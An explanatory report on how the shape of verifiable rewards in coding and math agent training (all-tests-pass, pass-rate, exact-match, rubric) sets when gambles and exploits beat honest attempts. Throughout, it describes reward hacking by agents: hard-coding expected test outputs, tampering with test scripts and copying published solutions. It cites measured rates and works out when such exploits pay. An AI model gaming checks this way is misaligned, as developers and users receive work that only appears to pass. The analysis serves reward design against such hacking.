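# Which verifiable rewards in coding and math agent training are convex

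## How coding and math agents are trained on checkable rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a procedure scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of large language models use it to improve a model's programming and mathematics after the model has learned to predict text. It suits these subjects because a computer can check much of the work by running a program against tests or comparing a final answer with a known one. A *verifiable reward* is a score that comes from checking an output against tests, a reference answer or stated criteria. Training on such scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

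Two rewards may both give 1 to a perfect solution but very different scores to one that is nearly right. This difference affects whether a model that is stuck learns to work towards a partial solution or to try something that will probably fail but would get the full score if it worked.

### The training loop

A *rollout* is one complete attempt by the model at one problem. In mathematics, it is usually reasoning that ends in an answer. A coding agent is a model that can open files, run commands and edit code over many steps, and its rollout is the whole session.

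*Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its first reasoning model, describes a training system with three parts. Generators run the current model to produce rollouts, which are attempts at a problem. Verifiers score each finished rollout. Trainers use the scores to adjust the model's weights and send the new weights to the generators, which keep running without a pause. The model attempts each problem several times so that the update can raise the probability of rollouts that scored above the average for that problem and lower the probability of the rest. Most developers do this with some version of an algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization).

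Even academic training runs produce more programs than anyone reads. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, used 16 rollouts on each of 64 problems for every update and made 768 updates, which comes to 1,024 rollouts per update and roughly 786,000 in a run. In a plain set-up, the checker's score is therefore the only information about quality that reaches the update. A rare behaviour can also spread, because if one rollout in 16 tries something unusual and scores well, the update makes that behaviour more likely.

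Developers also choose how hard the problems are. For *Magistral*, Mistral sampled 16 solutions to each math problem and dropped the problems that its model never solved or solved too easily. It then repeated the filtering with a stronger model, because the weaker one would have discarded many problems that were merely difficult. An earlier format check and this filtering cut about 699,000 math problems to 38,000. Such a filter keeps problems that the model solves only occasionally. These are the *hard problems* that matter in this report, on which the current model's honest attempts rarely earn full reward.

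### Expected reward

Li and colleagues write the objective of training in its usual form:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[R(x,y)]$$

Here $x$ is a problem from the training set $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is a rollout, and $R(x,y)$ is its reward. The model's *policy*, $\pi_\theta$, is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ produces each possible rollout. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest average reward.

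The training objective is the expected reward, which is an average, so it is neutral towards variation in the reward itself. Suppose one strategy earns 0.3 every time, while another earns 1 on three attempts in ten and 0 on the other seven. Both have an expected reward of 0.3, so they rank equally under the objective.

Researchers can change this on purpose. *RiskPO* (2025) describes risk-sensitive reinforcement learning as a family of methods that shape the whole distribution of rewards and not only its mean. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) uses one such method, exponential utility, which replaces the average with

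$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right].$$

The formula favours spread when $\beta$ is positive and penalizes it when $\beta$ is negative. As $\beta$ approaches 0, it reduces to expected reward. With $\beta = 2$, the steady way of working above is still worth 0.3 and the erratic one is worth about 0.54. With $\beta = -2$, the erratic one is worth only about 0.15. The paper uses a positive $\beta$ because ordinary training explores too little when the initial model puts nearly all its probability on a few kinds of answer.

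The ordinary objective doesn't favor gambles by itself, so a preference for them most likely comes from how work is scored. If a half-finished solution earns much less than half the reward, a policy that sometimes finishes and otherwise achieves nothing can earn more on average than one that reliably gets halfway. This is roughly what it means for a reward to be convex.

### Four rewards

One puzzle will serve for both a coding task and a math task. Mark $n$ points on a circle and join every pair with a straight chord, placing the points so that no three chords cross at the same spot inside. Into how many regions do the chords cut the disc? For one to five points the answers are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which looks like doubling. For six points the answer is 31. The correct formula starts with one region and adds one for each chord and one for each crossing:

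$$1 + \binom{n}{2} + \binom{n}{4}.$$

In this example, the coding task is to write a function that returns the number of regions for any $n$, and ten tests check it for $n = 1$ to $n = 10$. The math task is to give the number of regions for $n = 20$, which is 5,036.

The **all-tests-pass reward** is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. A program that only doubles its input passes the first five tests, fails the other five and earns 0. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) calls this a standard reward for code generation, but defines it using an ideal set of tests, whereas real sets have gaps.

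The **pass-rate reward** is the fraction of tests the program passes, so the doubling program earns 0.5. The code grader in *CERA-MoA* (2026) returns this fraction, but a setting switches it to the strict version.

The **exact-match reward** is 1 if the final answer equals the reference answer and 0 otherwise. On the math task, 5,036 earns 1, while the doubling answer, 524,288, and a near miss of 5,035 both earn 0. An answer can equal the reference even if it is written in different notation. For instance, the checker in *Localizing Credit at the Divergence* (2026) takes the answer from a marked box at the end of the rollout and uses algebra software to test whether it is equivalent to the reference.

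The **rubric reward** combines several criteria, each judged separately, usually by a language model. If the task were to prove the formula, one criterion might be that the proof explains why every four points give exactly one crossing, and another that it shows that each crossing adds a region. In a common construction, given in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), the judge returns yes or no on each criterion, and the reward is the sum of the weights of the satisfied criteria divided by the sum of all positive weights. With equal weights, the reward is the share of criteria met. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt with three requirements, where a response that meets two earns 2/3.

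Coding rewards can require every test to pass or give credit for the fraction that pass. Mistral's *Magistral* report describes an all-tests-pass reward for code, using 20 tests picked at random for each group of rollouts, and an exact-match reward for math. In both cases, a response in the right format earns 0.1 and a correct solution adds 0.9. A response can also earn 0.1 for keeping to the user's language and lose up to 0.1 for excessive length. JetBrains's *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) instead describes a reward equal to the fraction of tests passed on the company's own collection of coding tasks in twelve languages. JetBrains also uses a strict match for math problems without tools and a language-model judge for free-form answers.

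Alibaba's Qwen Team also reports a mixture of rewards in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). For repairs to real software projects, it uses a single pass or fail from a test script. The team accepts a script only if it fails on the broken version of the project and passes on the repaired one. Tests are a poor check of whether a web page looks right, so the team instead uses a rubric judge, whose checklists averaged 25.9 items in a trial on 671 web page tasks. The Chinese developer DeepSeek uses a much coarser rubric for mathematical proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a second model to grade each proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if the logic is sound but there are minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed.

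### Exploits and legitimate shortcuts

An *honest attempt* tries to solve the problem as its author intended. An *exploit* earns reward through a flaw in the grader or the environment without solving the problem. The simplest exploit in programming is hard-coding. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) describes an agent that reads the expected outputs from the test file and writes code that returns them instead of computing them. In the circle puzzle, such a program would contain a table of ten numbers. It would pass all ten tests but fail for $n = 11$, because the table has no entry for it.

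In a different rollout, the model counts the regions for one to five points by brute force, assumes without proof that the answer is a polynomial of degree four, and writes a program that fits such a polynomial to the five counts. The assumption could easily have been wrong, but it happens to be right, so the program gives the correct number for every $n$. The shortcut is unusual, but the program is still the region-counting function that the task required.

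| Program | Correct for which $n$? | Pass-rate reward | All-tests-pass reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula derived by reasoning | All | 1 | 1 |
| Polynomial fitted to five counts | All | 1 | 1 |
| Table of the ten expected outputs | 1 to 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Doubling | 1 to 5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The first three programs get identical scores, so training reinforces them equally. *The Verification Horizon* points out that tests for software tasks generally examine only the final state of the project, so they can show that a change passes but not how the agent arrived at it. Shao and colleagues similarly note that in mathematics, a model can reach the correct final answer through flawed logic or lucky errors and still receive an exact-match reward.

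Dash and colleagues are more optimistic about deterministic checkers, describing their rewards as reliable and not directly open to manipulation by the model. That seems fair when the model cannot reach the checker, but it is harder to defend when an agent works in the same file system as its tests. An automated review by the Qwen Team flagged 30% of its agents' sessions for fitting code to visible tests, about 8% for tampering with the evaluation machinery and about 4% for retrieving a published solution.

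Withholding some tests helps catch hard-coded programs, but can miss other programs that don't solve the problem in general. In *EvilGenie*, a benchmark of 154 hard programming problems, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) let agents see most of the tests for each problem and withheld 30%, up to a maximum of ten. On problems with clear specifications, no hard-coded program passed the hidden tests. Three programs from Anthropic's Claude Code agent passed both the visible and the hidden tests without solving the problem in general, because the tests covered the possible inputs poorly. Gabor and colleagues call such programs heuristic solutions, which typically compute small cases correctly and return a fixed value for large ones. They consider these a grey area, undesirable but perhaps a fair best effort. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* likewise does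 not count a heuristic as reward hacking unless there is evidence that the agent built it around the tests. Distinguishing the two requires a judgement about how the program came to be, which a test score does not capture.

Exploits and legitimate shortcuts can both fail. Either can be a *gamble*, which here means an attempt that usually fails but earns full reward when it succeeds. The polynomial fit would have earned nothing under an all-tests-pass reward if the true formula had been of a higher degree and the tests had reached far enough to show it. Gabor and colleagues found Claude Code hard-coding the answers to only a few of the tests, and some of those programs failed even the tests the agent could see. In the Qwen Team's review, sessions with signs of fitting to visible tests passed 52% of the time, against 60% for all sessions, while those that retrieved a published solution passed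 72% of the time. These are correlations, and agents may well turn to such methods on the problems they find hardest, so the figures do not show how likely each method is to succeed on a particular problem.

Whether a gamble is worth taking depends on those odds. On an easy problem, the honest attempt already earns close to 1, so a gamble can add little. On a hard one, the honest attempt may produce a program that passes most of the tests, a derivation with one wrong step, or a proof with a gap, and the four rewards give very different amounts of credit for such work. The less credit a reward gives, the smaller the chance of success at which a gamble breaks even. The choice of reward can therefore determine whether gambling is the best policy on a problem the model can hardly solve.

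## What it means for a reward to be convex, and when a gamble pays

Let $x$ measure progress on a problem from 0 to 1, for instance the share of tests a program passes, and let $f(x)$ be the reward for that much progress. A policy gets further on some attempts than on others, so its progress is a random quantity $X$. The reward is *convex* in $x$ if, for every way that $X$ could vary,

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X)] \ge f(\mathbb{E}[X]).$$

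The left side is the average reward, and the right side is the reward for average progress. This is Jensen's inequality, which Johan Jensen proved for convex functions in 1906. On a graph, the line segment joining any two points on the curve never goes below the curve. If the inequality always points the other way, the reward is *concave*. A straight-line reward gives equality and counts as both, so spreading progress out around the same average doesn't change the average reward.

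In the circle puzzle, suppose one policy always writes the doubling program, which passes 5 of the 10 tests. A second policy writes a correct program half the time and one that fails every test the other half. Both pass 5 tests on average, so both average 0.5 under the pass-rate reward. Under the all-tests-pass reward, the first policy always gets 0 and the second averages 0.5.

The table makes two such comparisons for four possible curves. In each, steady progress stands next to a spread with the same mean.

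| Reward curve | Always 0.5 | 0 or 1, equally likely | Always 0.8 | 0.6 or 1, equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Step at 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Step at 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Square root | 0.707 | 0.5 | 0.894 | 0.887 |

If progress is the fraction of tests passed, the pass-rate reward is a straight line and the all-tests-pass reward is a step at 1. The step is convex over the whole range from 0 to 1. Steady progress short of 1 earns nothing, so variation cannot lower the average reward.

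If a developer gives full reward for passing at least 7 of the 10 tests, the reward curve has a step at 0.7. Variation raises the average reward of a policy stuck at 5 tests, because some attempts reach the threshold, but lowers it for a policy that reliably passes 8. The curve is therefore neither convex nor concave. The square root is concave because each additional test passed adds less reward than the one before. The first test adds 0.316, and the tenth adds only 0.051.

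### Convex in what?

People sometimes call a right-or-wrong reward convex without naming a measure of progress, but the claim has no meaning until they name one. *F-GRPO* (2026), a paper on a variant of the GRPO algorithm, writes the general two-valued reward as $R_w$ for a wrong rollout and $R_c$ for a correct one, where $R_c$ is usually 1 and $R_w$ is 0 or −1. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$, its expected reward is

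$$R_w + (R_c - R_w)\,p,$$

which is a straight line in $p$. Measured against the chance of success, then, every two-valued reward is linear.

The same reward can be sharply convex in another variable. Suppose a math problem takes four steps, the model gets each step right independently with probability $s$, and any mistake makes the answer wrong. The average exact-match reward is then $s^4$, which is convex in $s$. Raising $s$ from 0.5 to 0.6 lifts the average from about 0.06 to 0.13, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 lifts it from about 0.66 to 1. As a function of the number of correct steps, the reward for a single attempt is 0 for three or fewer and 1 for all four.

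Underlying quality is a more awkward measure. Under the all-tests-pass rule, the hard-coded program for the circle puzzle earns full reward, while a far better program that is right for every $n$ except 10 earns 0. With a fixed set of tests, the reward isn't a function of quality, so it has no curve that could be convex or concave.

### The break-even rule

Suppose the honest attempt has an expected reward of $H$. The gamble earns $W$ with probability $p$ and $L$ otherwise, where $W$ is larger than $L$. The gamble has the higher expected reward when

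$$pW + (1-p)L > H.$$

Subtracting $L$ from both sides and dividing by $W-L$ gives

$$p > \frac{H-L}{W-L}.$$

The fraction on the right is the *break-even probability*. If $H$ is no higher than $L$, the gamble is worth taking at any chance of success. If $H$ is at least $W$, it is never worth taking.

*Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Shen, Tobia and colleagues, 2014) gives a similar formula for any choice with two possible outcomes. The probability of the better outcome equals the mean minus the worse outcome, divided by the difference between the two outcomes. Replacing the mean with $H$ gives the break-even probability.

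Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, doesn't change the break-even probability. *Knapsack RL* (2025), which studies how to divide rollouts among problems, likewise treats scores of 0 and 1 as equivalent to scores of −1 and 1. The small reward Mistral gives for correct formatting doesn't change the break-even probability either, if both the honest attempt and the gamble earn it.

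Suppose a hard coding problem has ten tests. The honest attempt has a 0.2% chance of passing all ten and otherwise passes six. The gamble has a 5% chance of passing all ten and otherwise passes none. It might involve guessing the formula or searching for a file of expected outputs that usually isn't there. These probabilities are invented for the example.

| Reward curve | Honest attempt | Gamble | Break-even probability |
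|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.60 | 0.05 | 60% |
| Step at 1 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.2% |
| Step at 0.7 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.2% |
| Square root | 0.78 | 0.05 | 78% |

The gamble is worth 25 times as much as the honest attempt under the all-tests-pass reward, but a twelfth as much under the pass-rate reward. Only the scoring changes between the two cases, not the model's abilities or the tests.

Jensen's inequality compares outcomes with the same mean, so it doesn't settle this example by itself, because the gamble here makes only a twelfth of the honest attempt's progress on average. Suppose the honest attempt always reaches progress $x$, the gamble reaches either 1 or 0, and the reward curve runs from $f(0)=0$ to $f(1)=1$. The gamble then breaks even when its probability of reaching 1 equals $f(x)$, the honest attempt's reward. A convex curve never rises above the straight line between its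 ends, so $f(x)$ is at most $x$. When $f(x)$ is less than $x$, a gamble can earn more reward on average while making less progress on average.

How much a convex reward lowers the break-even probability depends on its curve. If the reward were the square of the share of tests passed, the break-even probability in the example would be about 36%, and a gamble with a 5% chance of success would be a poor choice. It would still be about 8% with the fifth power, and would drop just below 5% with the sixth. The step at 0.7 is not convex, yet it makes the gamble as attractive as the step at 1 does. So convexity is neither necessary nor sufficient for a particular gamble to be worth taking. If the honest attempt passed one more test, the step at 0.7 would give it full reward and no gamble could beat it, while the step at 1 would still give it almost nothing.

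On an easier problem, where the honest attempt passed every test 80% of the time, the break-even probability would be 80% even under the all-tests-pass reward.

### Convex rewards and risk-seeking agents

In the example, the agent that picks the gamble is only maximizing expected reward. An agent can also gamble because its valuation of outcomes is convex. Shen and colleagues call an agent risk-neutral if it chooses the highest expected reward, risk-averse if its valuation of outcomes is concave, and risk-seeking if that valuation is convex.

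Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) gives the example of a choice between \$40 for sure and an even chance of \$100 or nothing. A risk-neutral agent takes the gamble, which is worth \$50 on average. Forethought proposes training AI systems to value extra resources less the more they have, for instance with the utility function $1-e^{-0.01w}$, where $w$ is wealth in dollars. With that function, the sure \$40 has a utility of 0.330 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.316, so the agent takes the \$40.

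The essay *All About Concave and Convex Agents* describes the opposite case, an agent whose utility doubles with every extra unit of resources. With 10 units, its utility is $2^{10}$, or 1,024. A gamble with a 1% chance of reaching 20 units and a 99% chance of losing everything has an expected utility of more than 10,000. In one of the essay's stories, such an agent owns nearly the whole Earth and attacks the last human's house, although its plan has a one in eighty billion chance of working and failure would destroy everything it has built.

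The curve in these cases is in the agent's preferences, which stay the same from task to task, whereas a convex reward is set by the grader, and the incentive to gamble disappears when the developer changes the scoring. If the essay's doubling agent faced the coding problem above, with its utility doubling for every test passed, it would still choose the honest attempt, which is worth about 66 to it, over the gamble, which is worth about 52. An agent whose utility tripled with each test would gamble, because the gamble would be worth roughly 2,950 to it and the honest attempt roughly 850. Choosing the 5% gamble under a pass-rate reward would therefore point to a strong taste for risk.

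Under the all-tests-pass reward, we can't infer the agent's taste for risk from the same choice, because only two rewards are possible. Berg, Rietz and Dickhaut (2008) explain in *On the Performance of the Lottery Procedure for Controlling Risk Preferences* that when there are only two possible prizes, a person's expected utility is linear in the probability of winning the larger one, whatever they think of risk. Anyone who prefers the larger prize therefore wants the highest chance of winning it. Economists have used this in laboratory experiments for decades. They can give people points, convert the points into a chance of winning, and choose the conversion so that cautious people act as if they liked risk.

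In one version, a participant with $f$ points wins the larger prize with probability $(f/2)^2$. One point for sure gives a 25% chance of the prize, while a coin flip between 0 and 2 points gives a 50% chance. Both options average one point, but the flip doubles the chance of winning, so even a very cautious person should take it. The conversion from points to probability is convex, so it favors gambling in the same way as a reward that is convex in the number of tests passed.

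Berg, Daley and colleagues (1986) tried this in *Controlling Preferences for Lotteries on Units of Experimental Exchange*, using pairs of bets with the same average number of points but different variances. According to the 2008 review, participants with a convex conversion nearly always chose the riskier bet, while those with a concave conversion mostly chose the safer one.

Habits can weaken the effect. The review also pools auction experiments that paid people in points, using a conversion designed to make them risk-neutral. This should have stopped them from bidding further above the risk-neutral amount as the item's value rose. When paid in dollars, people overbid by about 11 cents more for each extra dollar of value, and those who then switched to points hardly changed. For newcomers paid in points, the increase was about half as large, and it had almost disappeared when they returned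 for a second set of auctions. The break-even rule is similarly limited because it identifies the policy with the highest expected reward, which training may not reach.

Making a model averse to risk in its reward would not discourage the 5% gamble under an all-tests-pass rule. The rule has only two possible rewards, so cautious and reckless agents both prefer a 5% chance of full reward to a 0.2% chance. This limitation does not apply to Forethought's proposal, which concerns money and computing resources, where many outcomes are possible.

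It is less clear whether training on convex rewards would give a model convex preferences in general. *All About Concave and Convex Agents* suggests that developers might need steeper rewards to get a learning system to respond to small late improvements, and that this could produce convex agents, but its author doesn't claim to know. When developers deliberately change the training objective, as with the exponential utility described earlier, they can at least see the taste for risk in the objective itself.

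### Gambling near a point of no return

An agent close to a point from which it cannot recover can do best by gambling, even if its scoring rule is not convex and it has no preference for risk.

*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent whose budget grows or shrinks with its rewards. The agent has to stop if the budget reaches zero. It can therefore lose no more than it has, so a reward of $R$ counts as $\max(-b, R)$ when the budget is $b$. The value of an action is this reward, with losses capped, plus what the agent can expect to earn later if it survives. The cap on losses encourages the agent to take risks, but the prospect of losing its later earnings discourages it.

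Their main example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction. The assistant can ask for more detail, which earns 1 for certain. It can give a moderate answer, which earns 10 with probability 90% and loses 20 otherwise. Or it can give an extremely detailed answer, which earns 10 with probability 95% and loses 100 otherwise. The expected rewards are 1, 7 and 4.5, so the moderate answer is best. But if the budget is 10 and only one round remains, the assistant can lose at most 10. The expected rewards are then 1, 8 and 9, so the extremely detailed answer is best.

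Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that an agent with a large enough budget behaves as if it had no budget limit. With a small budget, it tends to gamble when little time remains and to play safe when many rounds remain, because early ruin would mean losing all the later rewards. They note that they don't use "risk-seeking" in the usual sense, which depends on the curvature of utility. But $\max(-b, R)$ is still convex, because it is flat below $-b$ and rises in a straight line above it. This convexity comes from the rule that stops the agent, not from the rewards themselves.

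Jarne Ornia and colleagues also tested several language models on a small version of the problem. The player starts with \$1 and in each round either takes a sure \$1 or flips a coin to win or lose \$10. The game ends if the money runs out. With three rounds, starting with the coin flip gives an expected final wealth of \$6.88, against \$6.50 for starting with the sure dollar. OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet all chose the coin flip when the prompt encouraged long reasoning. They took the sure dollar when the prompt asked for a quick answer, or when the game lasted ten rounds. Two models without extended reasoning always took the sure dollar. The researchers present these results as qualitative only. The prompt also told the models to maximize expected returns, so the test measured whether they could work out the best plan, not whether they favored risk.

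Like a cap on losses, an irreversible catastrophe can make a gamble the best choice. In *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (Chen, 2026), a risk-neutral agent moves along a line with such a catastrophe at one end. In one setting, the safe action always moves the agent 16 places towards the catastrophe. The risky action moves it 30 places away with probability 40% and 50 places closer otherwise, which averages 18 places closer. The safe action loses less ground on average, but the best policy takes the risky one in the 16 positions nearest the catastrophe.

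Every policy eventually leads to ruin, and only a lucky move can delay it. The agent gambles despite a penalty of 100,000 for ruin because it discounts the future, so a later ruin counts for less. Chen calls this the hail Mary effect and found it in all 69 declining settings he tested. A simple agent learned the same policy by trial and error, without being given the odds.

The result reverses when both actions improve the agent's position on average. With a safe gain of 1 and a risky gain that averages about 5, the best policy takes the safe gain near the catastrophe, because a bad outcome there would trigger it. The agent's long-run value is a convex function of its position in this cautious zone, but has no convex region in the declining settings, where the agent gambles. Convexity over a stretch of the line applies only to gambles whose outcomes stay within that stretch, and the risky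 action here can move the agent outside it.

These models only partly fit the training of coding and math agents. When the problems are separate, an agent that fails one can still attempt the next, so the need to survive has little effect on the risks it takes. The cap on losses still applies, because a failed rollout can't score below the lowest reward.

The closest parallel is probably the end of a long coding session with a step limit. Suppose the chance of finishing an honest repair has dropped from 10% to 0.2% because only a few commands remain, while a quick exploit would still work 5% of the time. If reward requires passing all the tests, the agent earns the most reward on average by working honestly early on and switching to the exploit near the end. With pass-rate scoring, a half-finished repair still earns credit for the tests it passes, so the agent has much less reason to switch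 as the limit approaches.

### The floor at zero and the harm left out

In the 6-of-10 example, the failed gamble earns 0 under the all-tests-pass reward, and so does an honest program that passes nine tests. Since the reward can't fall below zero, a model that would otherwise fail loses nothing by gambling. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026), a paper on training models to give several plausible answers, notes that rewards for correctness alone encourage a model to guess when it is uncertain. Under the break-even rule, if a blank answer and a wrong answer both earn 0, then $H$ equals $L$ and the break-even probability is zero, so any guess with some chance of being right is worth making. Penalizing wrong answers but not blank ones raises the break-even probability.

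What the penalty applies to matters more than its size. Suppose a grader could recognize failed gambles and subtract $c$ from their reward. With $W = 1$ and $L = -c$, the break-even probability becomes

$$\frac{H+c}{1+c}.$$

In the example, a penalty of just over 0.05 on failed gambles alone would make the honest attempt better than the gamble, even under the all-tests-pass reward. If the grader instead subtracts $c$ from every failure, the honest attempt also incurs the penalty 99.8% of the time, and the gamble still breaks even at a 0.2% chance of success, however large $c$ is. Penalizing only failed gambles requires a grader that can distinguish them from failed honest attempts.

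Jarne Ornia and colleagues reach a related conclusion about agents that cannot lose more than their budget. Making a bad outcome worse has no effect once the loss exceeds the budget. The designer has to make some other outcome more attractive instead, which is certain to work only if the agent has an action that never leads to the bad outcome. The limit is less rigid in model training, where the developer can set rewards below zero. But the advice to improve the alternative still applies, and in coding it means rewarding partial progress, which raises $H$. This works less well if the agent keeps some of the partial credit after a failed gamble.

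Giving credit to attempts that solve nothing can also cause problems. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) analyses rewards that give a little for correct format and more for a correct answer. When the model rarely solves a problem but can easily get the format right, the paper finds that training tends to push it towards outputs that earn the format credit, which it describes as reward hacking. A guaranteed 0.1 for format discourages gambles that break the format and succeed less than 10% of the time. But it doesn't discourage gambles that keep to the format, and it rewards correctly formatted outputs even when the answer is wrong.

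The rule also covers only effects that the grader scores. In the assistant example, the extreme answer is best for the agent near the end because the agent never bears most of the possible loss of 100. The person it works for may have to bear all of it, and for that person the moderate answer is still better, by 7 to 4.5. A coding agent's failed gamble might delete files or leave a project in a worse state, but under an all-tests-pass reward it would get the same 0 as a harmless failure. If each failed gamble in the 6-of-10 example did damage worth more than about 0.05 on the reward's scale, the developer would be better off with the honest attempt, though the gamble would still earn 25 times the reward. If the gamble is an exploit, the developer also gets nothing of value from the 5% of gambles that succeed.

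## Rewards that require every test to pass

If a program passes a fraction $r$ of its tests, the all-tests-pass reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r = 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } r < 1. \end{cases}$$

This is the step at 1 from the previous section, which is convex in $r$ because steady progress short of 1 earns nothing.

### The chance of passing ten tests

The reward is also convex in the model's skill, much like the exact-match reward in the four-step math problem. Suppose a problem has $K$ tests and each program passes each test with probability $s$, independently of the others. The expected reward is

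$$\mathbb{E}[R] = s^K.$$

The second derivative, $K(K-1)s^{K-2}$, is never negative, so the expected reward is convex in $s$.

Take ten tests and a model that always works at $s = 0.8$. It passes eight tests on average, but it passes all ten only $0.8^{10}$, or 10.7%, of the time. A second model picks between two approaches at random. One is always right, and the other passes each test with probability 0.6. This model also passes eight tests on average, but its expected reward is

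$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.6^{10} + 1^{10}\right) \approx 0.503.$$

Nearly all of that comes from the approach that is always right. The weaker approach contributes only 0.003.

Adding tests widens the gap. With ten tests, the second model's expected reward is 4.7 times the first's. With 20, the number Mistral used for *Magistral*, the first model's expected reward drops to 0.012 while the second's stays at 0.50, a ratio of about 43. A developer who adds tests to catch more wrong programs also makes the reward more convex in $s$, at least if the new tests are independent of the old ones.

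### Tests that pass or fail together

Tests usually aren't independent. A program with a syntax error fails all of them, and a program with the right algorithm tends to pass most or all of them. At the extreme, all ten tests pass together with probability $s$ and otherwise fail together. The expected reward is then $s$, a straight line, so variation no longer has an advantage.

Between these extremes, the tests might fall into groups, such as small inputs, large inputs and unusual cases. If the tests within each group always pass or fail together and the groups are independent, the exponent is the number of groups rather than the number of tests.

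| How the ten tests behave | Expected reward | Always $s=0.8$ | $s=0.6$ or $1$, equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | $s^{10}$ | 0.107 | 0.503 |
| Five groups of two | $s^5$ | 0.328 | 0.539 |
| Two groups of five | $s^2$ | 0.640 | 0.680 |
| One group of ten | $s$ | 0.800 | 0.800 |

With two groups, the erratic model has almost no advantage left. The steady model gains the most from correlation because its passes now fall in the same attempts. The erratic model already had some of this benefit, since its choice of approach affects all ten tests.

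Li and colleagues measured how often programs got partial scores while training a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model on a pass-rate reward. In groups of rollouts where the programs didn't all score the same, 47.2% of programs passed some tests but not all, and 77.5% of these groups contained at least three different scores. This shows that tests don't always pass or fail together. But the other 52.8% of programs passed every test or none, which would be unusual if ten tests were independent and $s$ were near the middle of its range. For real problems, the effective exponent is probably well below the number of tests, though these figures don't determine its value.

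Correlation between test results also affects which exploits earn the most. If a model recalls each of ten expected outputs with probability 0.8, independently, it passes all the tests 10.7% of the time. Successfully tampering with the test script makes every test pass. If tampering works 20% of the time and otherwise earns nothing, its expected reward is 0.2 when every test must pass, compared with 0.107 for recalling the outputs. Under the pass-rate reward, tampering still earns 0.2 on average, but recalling the outputs earns 0.8. Requiring every test to pass therefore discourages hard-coding individual outputs, but it may make attacks on the grader relatively more attractive.

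### When an exploit beats an honest attempt

With only two possible rewards, 1 and 0, the break-even probability is simply the honest attempt's chance of passing every test.

The next table gives the break-even probability for a problem with ten independent tests, assuming that a failed gamble passes none of them.

| Honest chance of passing each test | Break-even, all-tests-pass reward | Break-even, pass-rate reward |
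|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.80 | 10.7% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 95% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 99% |

The incentive to gamble on an exploit depends on the difficulty of the problem as well as on the scoring formula. On the hardest of these problems, almost any exploit with a real chance of working has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt. An exploit would have to work more than 90% of the time to do better on the easiest problems, where the choice between the two rewards hardly matters.

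The table also shows why a weak model gains little reward by improving. If training raises its chance of passing each test from 0.5 to 0.6, its expected reward rises from about 0.001 to 0.006. This is still less than the 0.01 expected from a gamble that passes every test once in a hundred attempts.

Developers limit the problem when they filter training data by difficulty, as Mistral did for math. Agentica's *DeepCoder 14B Preview* describes a similar filter, applied before training to part of the data for DeepCoder, an open coding model from 2025. If a model solves a problem about once in 16 attempts, an exploit has to work more than about 6% of the time to be worthwhile, so the filter discourages the least reliable exploits but not moderately reliable ones.

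If even one test has the wrong expected output, a correct program earns 0 under the all-tests-pass reward, while a program that copies every expected output earns 1. *X-Coder* (2026), a project that trains models on synthetic programming problems, reports that 5.27% of its individual tests have this error. If the errors were independent, about 42% of problems with ten tests would contain at least one wrong test, as would about 66% of problems with 20 tests. Errors probably cluster in certain problems, which would lower both figures. *X-Coder* uses the pass-rate reward, under which one wrong test in ten would lower a correct program's reward by only 0.1.

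### After several failed attempts

Many coding agents get more than one try. In *Bridging Online and Offline RL* (2026), the environment runs each program on all the tests and returns one failing public test, and the model then writes a new program. The paper uses a pass-rate reward, but a developer could instead give a reward of 1 if any attempt passes every test and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the model can solve half of its problems with probability 50% per attempt and can't solve the other half at all. It can't tell at the start which kind of problem it has. Its first honest attempt succeeds 25% of the time. Each failure then makes it more likely that the problem is one it can't solve. After $k$ failures, the probability that the problem is solvable is

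$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5^k}{0.5 \times 0.5^k + 0.5} = \frac{1}{1 + 2^k},$$

and the next honest attempt succeeds half that often.

| Failures so far | Chance the problem is solvable | Chance the next honest attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 20% | 10% |
| 3 | 11.1% | 5.6% |

If the model also has an exploit that works 10% of the time on either kind of problem, the exploit is worse than an honest first attempt and exactly as good as an honest third one. After three failures, with one attempt left, the exploit is better, because an honest attempt now has only a 5.6% chance of success. The scoring and the exploit haven't changed, but the honest attempt is less likely to work because the failures are evidence that the problem is hard.

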